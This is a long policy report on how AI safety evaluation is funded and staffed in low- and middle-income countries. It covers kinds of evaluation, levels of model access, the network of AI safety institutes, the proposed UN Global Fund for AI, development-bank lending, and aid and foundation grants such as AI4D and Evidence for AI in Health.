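# Funding and capacity for AI evaluation outside wealthy countries

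## What an AI evaluation team does and what it needs

In July 2025, nine members of an international network of government AI institutes tested AI agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running the models. Singapore's institute ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform.

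AI evaluation is the empirical testing of an AI model or system to establish what it can do, how it fails and what risks it carries. Rigorous evaluation requires skilled staff, computing power, access to the models and lasting funding, and most teams that have all four are in a few rich countries. The systems are used much more widely. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, ranks India and Brazil second and third in ChatGPT use, after the United States. A team in a low- or middle-income country (the World Bank's income groups below high income) can often contribute to a test, as Kenya did, without having the means to run one alone.

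### Evaluation, audit and assurance

At its simplest, an evaluation is a set of tasks for a model and a rule for scoring the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for outside evaluators, sets out the usual sequence. A team first states why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. It then checks whether any public benchmark, or ready-made test set, measures that ability at a useful level of difficulty. Next it settles the wording of the prompts, the number of questions and the scoring method, and experiments with prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the test is meant to capture, a step called elicitation. The team uses small trial runs to find faults in the code before paying for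 the full run.

A second language model often grades the responses, so people have to check a sample of its grades against their own. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a model can score high by finding the answers online or low by misreading the instructions.

An audit is a structured, independent examination of a specific system that is deployed or close to deployment, and it ends in documented findings. Auditors may run their own evaluations or check the developer's, and they also examine the policies and procedures around the system. AI assurance is the wider set of services that give others grounds to trust an AI system. It includes evaluation, auditing, standards and certification, which attests that a product or a professional meets defined requirements. National accreditation bodies judge whether an organisation is competent to provide assurance. Most of the practitioners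 Dias interviewed in Asia, Africa and Latin America said that few people there use the word "assurance"; the same work is called "responsible AI", "trust and safety" or "compliance". Searching only for "assurance" will therefore undercount this work.

Evaluators also differ in their ties to the system they evaluate. Second-party evaluators work for a client or funder with a stake in the system, while third-party evaluators are outsiders with no such tie. Common usage is looser. The international network's guide addresses "third-party evaluators" and advises them on jobs for private firms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, uses "third-party assessments" for outside checks that its member companies arrange on their own models. Under the stricter definition, much of this work is second-party. Some organisations do both kinds. The Eticas Foundation, which published *Open Veins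 of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), is the nonprofit arm of a group whose commercial arm audits for paying clients. The foundation publishes methods and supports community-led audits.

To be independent in practice, an evaluator needs more than a lack of ties to the developer. Adan and colleagues add that it must be able to run and repeat the tests, and that its institution must last long enough to keep testing. A university group may be able to publish whatever it finds but still depend on a temporary free account to run its tests.

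### Three objects of testing

"Evaluation capacity" covers quite different jobs, and treating them as one causes much confusion. A team may evaluate a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) before release, a released model in a particular language or setting, or a deployed system.

Evaluation teams test a frontier model before release to look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, while the developer can still change its plans. A team needs machine-learning engineers, specialists in the danger being tested, and secure ways to handle what they see. Most importantly, it needs the developer's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary. Even teams that get access may have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's institute and the evaluation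 group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team can use such a short period only if it already employs the staff it needs. None of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined documents any access to a model before release, so their evidence arrived after the developers had made their decisions.

Once a model is on the market, anyone with an account can query it, and the scarce resource is local knowledge. A widely used English benchmark for social bias covers age, disability, gender, race, religion and several other categories, but leaves out caste. Dias recounts that evaluators building an Indian version checked the existing questions by hand, rewrote or added to them, had annotators confirm that they made sense locally, machine-translated them into seven Indian languages, checked the translations and devised new measures. They did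 all of this before running the first experiment. Most of the expense of such work is probably people's time, with query fees on top.

A deployed system includes the model, the data it draws on, the filters, the screen an official looks at, and the official. Tests of the underlying model miss faults that enter through the other parts. This is a serious gap in developing countries, where applications often rest on open models that someone else built. Eticas, for example, has audited a child-welfare system in Latin America that predicts risk for a national government. An audit like this needs statisticians, lawyers and people who can interview the affected families, along with the agency's records of what happened to them. Testing a predictive score like this may take very little computing. Methods for testing whole systems are also less settled. *International consensus and open questions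 in AI evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of discussions within the network, records agreement that evaluators should test whole systems but no agreement yet on how.

Support for one of these jobs may do little for the others. Cloud computing does not help an auditor who cannot get the agency's records, and having skilled Kiswahili annotators does not get a team invited by a frontier developer.

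### What a team needs

**Staff.** Technical tests require programmers, statisticians and machine-learning specialists, while studies of a system's effects on people require social scientists and lawyers. Each field in which a system is used also requires its own experts. Dias attributes the shortage of staff in developing countries to the price of training, the scarcity of courses and the emigration of skilled people. An understaffed team can still produce scores, but without time to read transcripts it may report a fault in the test as a fault in the model. Equipment does not make up for a lack of staff. In a University of Barcelona study of AI for fetal ultrasound, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but all the analysis took place in Spain. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so Adan and colleagues conclude that hardware did not keep the African sites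 out of the analysis.

Computing power limits how many questions a team can ask, how many attempts it can allow at each, and whether it can repeat the test on the next model. With too few questions or attempts, a difference between two models may be due to chance. Dias gives Google Cloud prices from about $500 a month for the weakest graphics processors to $64,000 for the strongest. Teams that run models on their own modest machines may have to compress a large model to make it fit, and the compressed copy can perform worse than the version the public uses. The international network's guide tells evaluators to compare early results with published scores to catch this. It leaves open whether cheaper, cut-down tests count as good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which France's institute advises teams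 with little money to start with light tests and run deeper ones only where those show a signal.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of model access. With black-box access, a team sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows some internal quantities, such as the probability the model gave each word of an answer. White-box access lets the team examine the whole model and train it further to see what it can be made to do. A team that can use only the public product may conclude that the model lacks an ability when a safety filter is hiding it. Query rate limits can also keep the sample too small for a firm result.

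Developers have reasons to restrict access. Outsiders could leak what they learn, researchers have shown that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces and legal agreements can address most of these concerns, though they concede that some privacy tools are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use. How much restricted access limits an evaluation depends on the question. Querying a chatbot is often enough to learn whether it gives unsafe answers in Kiswahili. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the obstacle is a shortage of computers and engineers rather than permission.

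An evaluation team needs test questions that fit both the ability being tested and the local setting. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, built its Uhura benchmark by translating two English tests into six African languages. This makes it possible to compare languages, but the questions may carry assumptions from the places where they were written. A developer's training data may also already contain public tests, which would inflate the model's score. Writing new questions and keeping them private avoids this problem but takes more labour.

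**Legal protection.** Researchers who probe a model for weaknesses risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts have called for protections against this. Without them, a prudent team drops its most aggressive tests, which may be the ones that would have found a weakness. Privacy law can also obstruct evaluators. To test AI safety within the law, the Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence, a research organisation in Kenya, resorted to blockchain cryptography and federated learning, which leaves data on local devices. Dias thinks simple anonymisation could have protected people equally well for a fraction of the cost.

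A **mandate** is an official duty or power to test. Without one, an evaluator depends on goodwill for access, and nobody has to act on its findings. Draft EU rules would state explicitly that the European Commission's access extends to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). Copying the European approach carries risks for a poorer country because the EU's requirements have drawn threats of tariffs, and Dias doubts that most developing economies could withstand similar pressure. A mandate also does not supply the other items on this list. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate that runs for several years, but no public record shows that it has dedicated computing.

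**Standing funding** is multi-year money for an institution and its staff, whereas project funding ends with one study. Project funding can pay for excellent single studies, but providers replace and update their models, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues examined had time-limited resources. When such a project ends, its paper remains available, but the team may disband and lose its access.

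### Who pays, and in what form

UN agencies and development banks are multilateral funders, meaning that many states own or govern them. UN agencies spend contributions from states and other donors, while development banks such as the World Bank mainly lend to governments. An aid agency spends one government's money. Germany's GIZ, for instance, worked with Eticas and experts from Africa and the Asia-Pacific on a method for assessing AI risks, which they piloted in six settings. Foundations give from private endowments, and AI companies mostly give access to their own products. Finally, a national treasury can fund a public institute from taxes for as long as the government in power wants one.

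The form of funding matters as much as the amount. A team does not have to repay a grant and can usually spend it on salaries. A loan must be repaid with interest, so a finance ministry must first decide that testing is worth borrowing for. This seems most plausible when a government is already borrowing to build a digital service and can include an audit in the project. Loans are a poor fit for small groups of independent researchers.

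Credits are prepaid use of a supplier's service. They pay only for queries or processor time, and they run out. Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of the programmes the African teams used and found none that offered long-term access with automatic renewal. Amazon's research credits run in twelve-month cycles. OpenAI does not disclose how long its support lasts and decides on each new application at its discretion. IrokoBench, a benchmark for 17 African languages, drew on five short-term sources, a mixture of grants and credits. Help in kind is any other support given as goods or labour: training, seconded staff, free testing software such as the UK institute's Inspect, or a partner that runs the tests itself.

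These forms leave the evaluator with different amounts of control. Adan and colleagues count equipment paid for by a foundation grant as the evaluator's own for the length of the grant, but a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can withdraw them. The Hewlett Foundation paid for the processors that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used in a study of speech recognition, and had no say in the study's design. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, however, calls philanthropic support for such assessments unpredictable and insufficient. Uhura tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its researchers worked there. They published independently, and nothing suggests that the company shaped the findings, but on a strict reading this is second-party work.

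### The AI safety institutes and their network

Governments fund the best-known evaluation teams, the AI safety institutes, which are public bodies set up to test advanced AI and develop methods for doing so. The UK's began in 2023 as a taskforce on frontier models. The United States and Japan followed in early 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and the EU gave it to its AI Office, the only one of the group with regulatory powers. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives part of the reason for creating these bodies. Developers were testing their own models without a common standard, and only government bodies authorised to handle the information could run some tests related to national security.

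Ten countries and the EU agreed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, and its *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list adds Kenya to the Seoul group and omits Germany and Italy. At the launch meeting, NIST, the US standards agency, announced the results of the network's first joint test and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound.

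In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a new focus on the science of measurement and named the UK as coordinator. The membership did not change, and when the ten members met again in Seoul in 2026, Kenya was still the only low- or middle-income country among them, although Dias points out that India and China also have AI safety bodies.

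## Budget records: the United Nations and the development banks

In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. It was still a proposal in late November. The most detailed plan for it covers computing, data, training and national strategies, but includes no money for testing AI systems. An existing, much smaller UN fund had attracted $8.6 million by March 2026, and its AI project supported diplomacy. Development banks may pay for more testing than their budgets show, because a loan for a digital service can include an audit under a general heading such as consultancy.

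### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The idea came from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Guterres established in 2023. In September 2024 the group recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have enough capacity to understand what AI could do for it, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. The group thought existing UN funds were unsuitable because they struggled to raise private money, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay organisations outside the UN. The last restriction matters for evaluation because many evaluators work in universities, nonprofits and national institutes.

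UN member states took up the recommendation the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the proposed fund into account, but did not agree to create the fund. The UN tracks this request on a page called *Objective 5.9*, which marks it as completed because Guterres submitted a report. A companion page, *Objective 5.7*, lists a UNESCO conference and two publications among the completed steps towards building AI capacity. Readers of these pages could conclude that the UN had dealt with financing before any donor had paid.

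The main budget document on this subject is Guterres's report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (UN 2025; A/79/966, 2 July 2025). It proposes a fund with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of the least equipped countries over two to four years. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide the fund, and independent technical panels would assess proposals. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and would close once it had met its goals.

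Two of the advisory body's other recommendations advanced much faster. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both need far less money than the fund. The panel's 40 experts tell governments what is known about AI, which is useful to evaluators, but they do not test countries' systems.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, the top of the earlier range. In his speech, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, he said the fund would build skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". He also called for AI to be safe for everyone, but did not list safety testing among the fund's purposes.

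The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, used its *Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to ask the meeting to expand financing for AI infrastructure and to establish the fund as part of that. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance* reports that Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create the fund.

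Consultations before the Geneva meeting may help explain why testing gets overlooked. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, including civil society, academics and companies, ranked safety first. Evaluation capacity belongs to both subjects. When officials plan the two subjects separately, they can spend the capacity budget on computers and courses while the safety discussion produces unfunded principles.

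The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 128 speeches out of 194 that mentioned AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September. French President Emmanuel Macron said that countries must "build the capacity to audit these models", as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That is much closer to evaluation than anything in the 2025 plan, but he described a goal without pledging money to the fund. At the same session, US President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Although he was not talking about the fund, his remark makes an early American contribution look unlikely.

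The most recent evidence comes from a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. Guterres told delegates that he had proposed a global capacity-building fund, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He still described the fund as a proposal more than two years after the advisory body recommended it. Nothing in the accounts of the summit suggests that the General Assembly had established the fund or that a donor had paid into it, though the accounts could omit informal promises.

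Accounts of the Bridgetown speech differ on whether the fund is meant to pay for local safety testing. WAM reports a call to strengthen countries' capacity to test AI safety in their local contexts, and mentions the fund separately. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*, which retells a UN News story, gives local safety testing as the fund's purpose. *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*, from Kenya's Radio Generation, describes a fund for the skills, resources and institutions that countries need to oversee AI. Guterres may therefore have widened the fund's purpose since 2025. But the speech would not commit a future steering committee to pay for testing, and the written plan still leaves it out.

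Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action made only a general request for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity. It also reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors. Such pools could help evaluators if the access rules gave them time on the machines. The fund will also lose its main advocate, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

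### What the fund would buy

The 2025 plan sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity" based on their computing power, data, skilled workers, international links, national strategy and digital economy. A country's tier indicates which kinds of finance it can realistically attract.

| Tier | Typical situation | Finance that the plan considers realistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few specialists, little usable data, usually no national strategy | Domestic revenue, philanthropy and aid |
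| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, first pilots in health, education and farming | Domestic revenue, philanthropy and aid |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or computing clusters, new start-ups, a strategy in use | A growing mix of philanthropy, development-bank money and public-private partnerships |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use in government and business, a skilled workforce, stable power | A growing mix of philanthropy, development-bank money and public-private partnerships |
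| 4, "AI developers" | Home-grown foundation models (large general-purpose models) and advanced research | Mostly private investment and borrowing |

No tier includes the ability to test an AI system. The upper tiers include risk-management laws and work on international standards, but a country could meet every listed condition without employing a single evaluator. The scale therefore measures how well a country can build and use AI, and is a poor guide to whether anyone there can test it.

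The fund would concentrate on tier 0, and on tier 1 where appropriate. It would aim to give countries what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible capacity", the least a country needs to start working with AI. This consists of computing, data, skills, the ability to reuse and adapt other organisations' pre-trained models, a national strategy and international collaboration. A country with this capacity should be able to run pilots, write informed rules, improve its data, keep more of its skilled people and take part in negotiations on standards.

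The plan groups countries' needs under six headings: computing (with energy and connectivity), data sets, models and examples of their use, skills, national strategy, and international cooperation. None of the headings is for testing or auditing, and the rest of the text doesn't cover them either. The plan uses the word "evaluation" several times, but only for judging proposals or checking whether funded projects worked. The closest passages advise governments to identify the safeguards each sector needs, and mention a German training course in which officials develop tools for assessing the impact of algorithms. Officials can learn to complete an impact assessment without running the system they are assessing.

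The effect of this omission would depend on how recipients spent the money, because evaluators need some of the same things as developers. A programmer who can adapt an open model can probably learn to test one, a public computing cluster can be used for both development and testing, and a new data set in a low-resource language could supply test questions. The plan does not provide the other things an evaluation team needs, such as access to closed models, legal protection, an official mandate and salaries that continue after the fund closes.

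The fund could also increase the amount of testing that countries need. Reusing a pre-trained model saves a developer time and money, but the new system inherits the model's weaknesses, and adapting the model may add new faults. If the fund succeeded, ministries in many countries would be piloting such systems in clinics and schools. Unless the plan also paid for testing, those countries would have more untested systems than before.

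The best argument for the plan's priorities is that basics have to come first. A country with unreliable electricity and almost no AI specialists cannot host a laboratory for testing frontier models. The argument is weaker for smaller tests, such as checking a public chatbot's medical advice in a local language. People in tier 0 countries can already use chatbots built abroad, so these tests would be useful even before those countries have their own AI industry.

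Cost does not explain the omission either. The plan expects most recipients to come from 92 vulnerable UN member states, which are the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. An equal split of $1 billion to $3 billion among all 92 would give each about $11 million to $33 million in total. The actual fund would choose fewer countries, so the average would be higher. A year's use of the most powerful processors in the Google Cloud price list that Dias cites costs about $770,000. Even the lowest of these budgets would probably cover a small testing team.

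The payment rules could still discourage a government from creating such a team. One option in the plan is to release grants only when a country reaches agreed milestones. In a passage on debt relief, Guterres suggests possible milestones: a minimum of computing infrastructure, a given number of trained professionals, or a finished national strategy. A ministry paid on those terms has good reason to buy processors and run courses, but it would receive no grant money for publishing a finding that its new benefits system makes mistakes.

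### Announcements and actual money

Guterres is sceptical of the large funding announcements common in this field. Early in 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, and the EU launched €200 billion of investment in AI. The UN financing report calls many aspects of such announcements preliminary and notes that several do not clearly identify where the money will come from. It also finds the coverage uneven, because even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

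These headline figures do not show how much would go to evaluation. The report's passages on funding announcements, UN agency programmes and support in kind describe ten different initiatives as examples. Only one, the German course for officials, includes anything close to evaluation, and none explicitly pays for tests of an AI system. This is a rough indication, because the descriptions are only a sentence or two long and a broad programme could include testing that its summary omits. One in ten is also a count of examples, not a reliable estimate of the share of money.

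Guterres's proposed sources of money for the Global Fund are also uncertain. Governments and foundations would provide most of it voluntarily. Large technology platforms could contribute between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. The companies' contributions would be donations, so they could stop making them. The plan's precedent is a charge on airline tickets for global health, which took almost twenty years to raise over $2.5 billion.

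The UN's existing Digital Cooperation Fund, launched in 2023, gives a better idea of what donors have been willing to pay. Its 2025 annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), records $8.6 million in total commitments by March 2026. The target for the new fund is about 350 times as large. Nine governments and three philanthropic organisations made the commitments. The largest was $2 million. Neither the United States nor China is among the donors.

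The fund has four active areas, called windows: AI governance, digital public infrastructure, global digital cooperation and open-source software. None is for testing AI. The AI governance project kept scientists and policymakers involved while governments negotiated the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The fund is now raising money to run the panel and help people from developing countries attend the Dialogue in person. Better representation may give those countries more influence over testing standards, but it does not give them staff to run the tests.

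The infrastructure window comes closest to AI assurance. It supports safeguards for shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, with more than 250 recommended practices linked to measurable outcomes. Nine countries are applying the safeguards and another sixteen have asked for help. The safeguards could encourage governments to keep better records and give people a way to complain, both of which would help an auditor. But a government could still adopt a recommended practice without measuring, for example, how often an identity system fails to recognise a person's face.

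Even a new funding window for testing might not pay independent evaluators. The Digital Cooperation Fund introduced a rule that lets universities and nonprofits join a UN project as outside partners only if they bring their own resources. They receive no money from the UN organisations involved and have no vote on funding or project decisions. A well-funded institute in a rich country can accept those terms much more easily than a small African research group. Guterres's plan for the larger fund does not specify whether independent research groups could receive grants directly.

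### Development banks

Development banks already finance some AI capacity projects, sometimes with private investors. Guterres wants them as partners in the Global Fund because they know how to finance technology infrastructure and work with the governments concerned. A bank could add a loan to a grant from the fund, so the same donation would support a larger project.

This arrangement suits data centres better than testing teams. A data centre costs a great deal at the start and then provides a service for years, so a government can sensibly borrow for it and repay gradually. A testing team needs relatively little equipment but has to pay salaries every year, and it earns no revenue to repay a loan. The UN plan suggests bonds, repaid from donors' long-term pledges, especially for large infrastructure such as data centres, though it also mentions training programmes and national strategies.

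Debt relief might be a better source of long-term funding. Under the plan's "debt-for-AI capacity swaps", a creditor would cancel part of a country's debt if the government spent an equivalent amount on AI infrastructure, skills and institutions. The government could use money already in its budget to pay a public testing body for several years. Guterres does not suggest this use, and the finance ministry would have to choose it over the hardware and training in his examples.

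Searching a bank's budget for a line called "AI evaluation" would probably miss some of the testing it finances. The budget for a loan to build a new welfare system, for example, might list software, equipment, training and consultants. The software contract could require tests before the government accepts the product, and the consultants could audit the finished system for errors that affect particular groups. The Inter-American Development Bank has paid for audits of deployed systems. Budget headings are too broad to show how often banks fund such work, so researchers would have to read contracts and consultants' terms of reference.

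Even with better accounting, testing funded within a loan would usually be second-party, because the ministry launching the system or the bank financing it chooses the tester. People affected by the system may never see the results unless the contract requires publication, and the testing may end when the loan closes.

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country would create a global AI hub with development banks, international organisations, companies and universities. Xinhua reports that the hub's goals include using AI for climate change, health and food security. Any working systems that result will need evaluation, but the list of goals does not show whether anyone has budgeted for it.

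### Training, assessments and the new networks

UN agencies give much of their help in kind, as courses, advice and shared tools. UNESCO has a programme on AI for the public sector. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs the AI Skills Coalition, whose 50 partners provide training, including basic AI literacy for the general public. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) assesses countries' AI "landscape" and readiness. The three agencies collaborated on the UN AI Resource Hub, an online directory of AI activities by 55 UN bodies in more than 165 countries.

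The UN AI Resource Hub lists training, mentoring, research placements and fellowships. These could ease the shortage of evaluators if they taught people to design tests and check the results, but teaching general AI literacy would help less. Even a specialist course has limited value if its graduates cannot find work as evaluators at home, and short fellowships do not create permanent jobs.

The readiness assessments are the easiest of these programmes to confuse with evaluation. They cover whether a country has reliable infrastructure, trained people, suitable laws and a plan for using AI, whereas an evaluation tests a particular system. A country could do well in a readiness assessment while its health ministry used a chatbot that gave dangerous advice in a minority language. A funder can use the assessment to help judge whether a country has the people and computers to set up a testing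 team, but a minister cannot use it to determine whether a product is safe to launch.

The UN's newest effort links training and research centres. In his 2025 report, Guterres invited member states to create centres for AI cooperation and connect them through a UN-supported network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted the idea at an event in New York that September, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. By November 2026, the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building had 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM.

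This network reaches much further than the network of AI safety institutes, but its purpose is broader than testing. The centres are meant to share knowledge and build many kinds of capacity. Some may have people who could evaluate AI systems, but one cannot tell from the number of centres how many do, or whether any has money for evaluation. Guterres envisaged universities, companies and governments supporting the centres in kind, so a centre's ability to test could depend heavily on its host.

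China offers developing countries another forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), an article on a trade news site, reports that it launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. The organisation could become a significant source of support for evaluation if it gave members computing power, model access or money for local testing teams. The signatures show political interest, but they don't show whether it has provided any of this, or what each government will contribute or receive.

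## Grant records: aid agencies, foundations and companies

Aid agencies and foundations already pay for some evaluation in low- and middle-income countries. The largest programme devoted to it appears to be one that offers $60 million to evaluate AI tools that frontline health workers use. But most of the money goes to finding out whether a tool improves people's lives, and far less to testing how the system behaves and fails. Four large recent pledges for AI in the public interest add up to about $1.2 billion, and none of the funders' announcements lists independent testing as a condition of the money. Announcements rarely include the terms of the grant agreements, so a funder could require tests in a contract without announcing them.

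### Two meanings of "evaluation"

In development work, "evaluation" usually means impact evaluation, which measures a programme's effect on people. To evaluate an AI assistant for clinics this way, researchers might give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of clinics and compare patients' health a year later. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, specialises in impact evaluation. J-PAL's *Partnership for AI Evidence (PAIE)* describes plans for randomised studies of whether AI applications help or harm people, especially those in poverty.

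A safety or performance evaluation tests the system itself. A team might ask the same assistant thousands of questions, in every language its patients speak, and record how often and in what way its advice is wrong.

Performance tests and trials can lead to different conclusions about the same tool. An assistant can pass every performance test but have no effect because nurses ignore it. It can also improve average health while giving dangerous advice to speakers of one minority language. Trials are poor at detecting rare harms. Even if 3,000 patients go through a trial without a serious injury, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. A performance test can deliberately include rare cases, but it can't show whether a nurse would have caught the bad advice. It is also easier to repeat when the developer updates the model, whereas a trial may take two years.

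Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that AI evaluation should join the evaluation work development agencies already do, rather than become a separate bureaucracy. These agencies have spent decades learning to set baselines and track outcomes. Joining them could open established evaluation budgets to AI testers. But the staff are different, and a team of economists and survey workers can run an excellent trial without anyone who could examine the AI model.

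### AI4D and the AI Evidence Alliance

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) run Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), one of the main aid programmes in this field. It began in 2020 with C$20 million from IDRC and Sweden's aid agency for work in Africa. At the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in 2023, IDRC and FCDO announced a larger programme worth £38 million (C$68 million). In 2024 they added £20 million (C$35 million) to extend it to poorer countries in the Indo-Pacific. The 2023 programme absorbed several earlier ones, so adding up every figure on AI4D's timeline might count some money twice.

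AI4D has four pillars: policy and governance; skills, data and computing; innovation; and scaling. Evaluation is not one of them, although "research and evidence" is one of the priorities across all four. The programme also supports the Global Index on Responsible AI, which, like the UN's readiness assessments, compares countries (138 in the first edition) rather than AI products.

The programme's clearest investment in evaluation is the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which its funders launched in Cape Town in September 2025. The UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* values the alliance at £2.75 million, including £1 million from the FCDO, and describes it as part of a wider $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* gives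 a total of more than C$5 million, roughly the same amount, but lists Google.org as a co-funder alongside IDRC, the FCDO and Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation that funds science. It is therefore unclear whether the £2.75 million includes money from Google.org.

J-PAL and the research organisation IDinsight run the Alliance, whose purpose is impact evaluation. J-PAL (2025) describes research on the social benefits and harms of AI tools in Africa and Asia, with support for locally led studies. This work is part of a broader J-PAL initiative that, according to MIT News, will hold funding competitions on questions such as whether chatbots can improve people's health. Amazon Web Services and the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt also support the initiative. J-PAL has received more than 100 expressions of interest from researchers and practitioners.

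The rules for one funding round suggest some overlap with safety evaluation. J-PAL (2025) mentions studies that use language models in place of human participants to check an algorithm for bias before real people use it. Doctoral students can apply for up to $50,000 under the same rules. Simulated participants are cheap, but they are useful only if the model imitates the relevant people well, which seems doubtful for communities whose languages it handles badly.

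AI4D's other Cape Town announcement, an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, comes closer to safety testing. The University of Cape Town will host the hub and lead it jointly with the Global Center on AI Governance. The British announcement says the hub will develop tools for detecting risks in several African languages and train students and policymakers. It is the twelfth AI4D laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and, according to IDRC, the first to concentrate on policy and governance. Neither funder gives the hub's budget, grant length or number of technical staff, so it is unclear whether it will become a testing team or remain mainly a policy centre.

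British money may also become harder to get. Rethink Priorities (2026), in a study for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects announced aid cuts to reduce the FCDO's role over the next few years. It estimates a 70 per cent chance, roughly, that official aid for AI will fall over the next five to ten years. This estimate is a small research team's judgement, based partly on one interviewee's view.

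### Foundation grants for testing tools in use

The Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation fund Evidence for AI in Health, a $60 million programme. It pays for studies of decision-support tools that health workers already use in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Vota (2026), in *Apply Now*, reports that only four of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023 took place in low- and middle-income countries.

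An early-stage tool can receive up to $1 million for a three- to twelve-month study of its safety, usability, adoption and initial cost-effectiveness. A tool that is ready for wider use can receive up to $3 million for one to two years of research into health outcomes, efficiency and fairness. The whole budget would cover about 20 of the largest awards or 60 of the smaller ones. Most of the funded work is impact evaluation, with some safety evaluation in the smaller awards.

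The programme's rules on location are unusually strict. An organisation registered and working in one of the three regions must lead each proposal, and at least 80 per cent of the funds must go to organisations there. This should leave more skilled people in those regions than a study run from London or Boston would. However, companies and mixed consortia can apply, and Vota's notice includes no requirement that the evaluator be independent of the developer, so some of the studies may be second-party.

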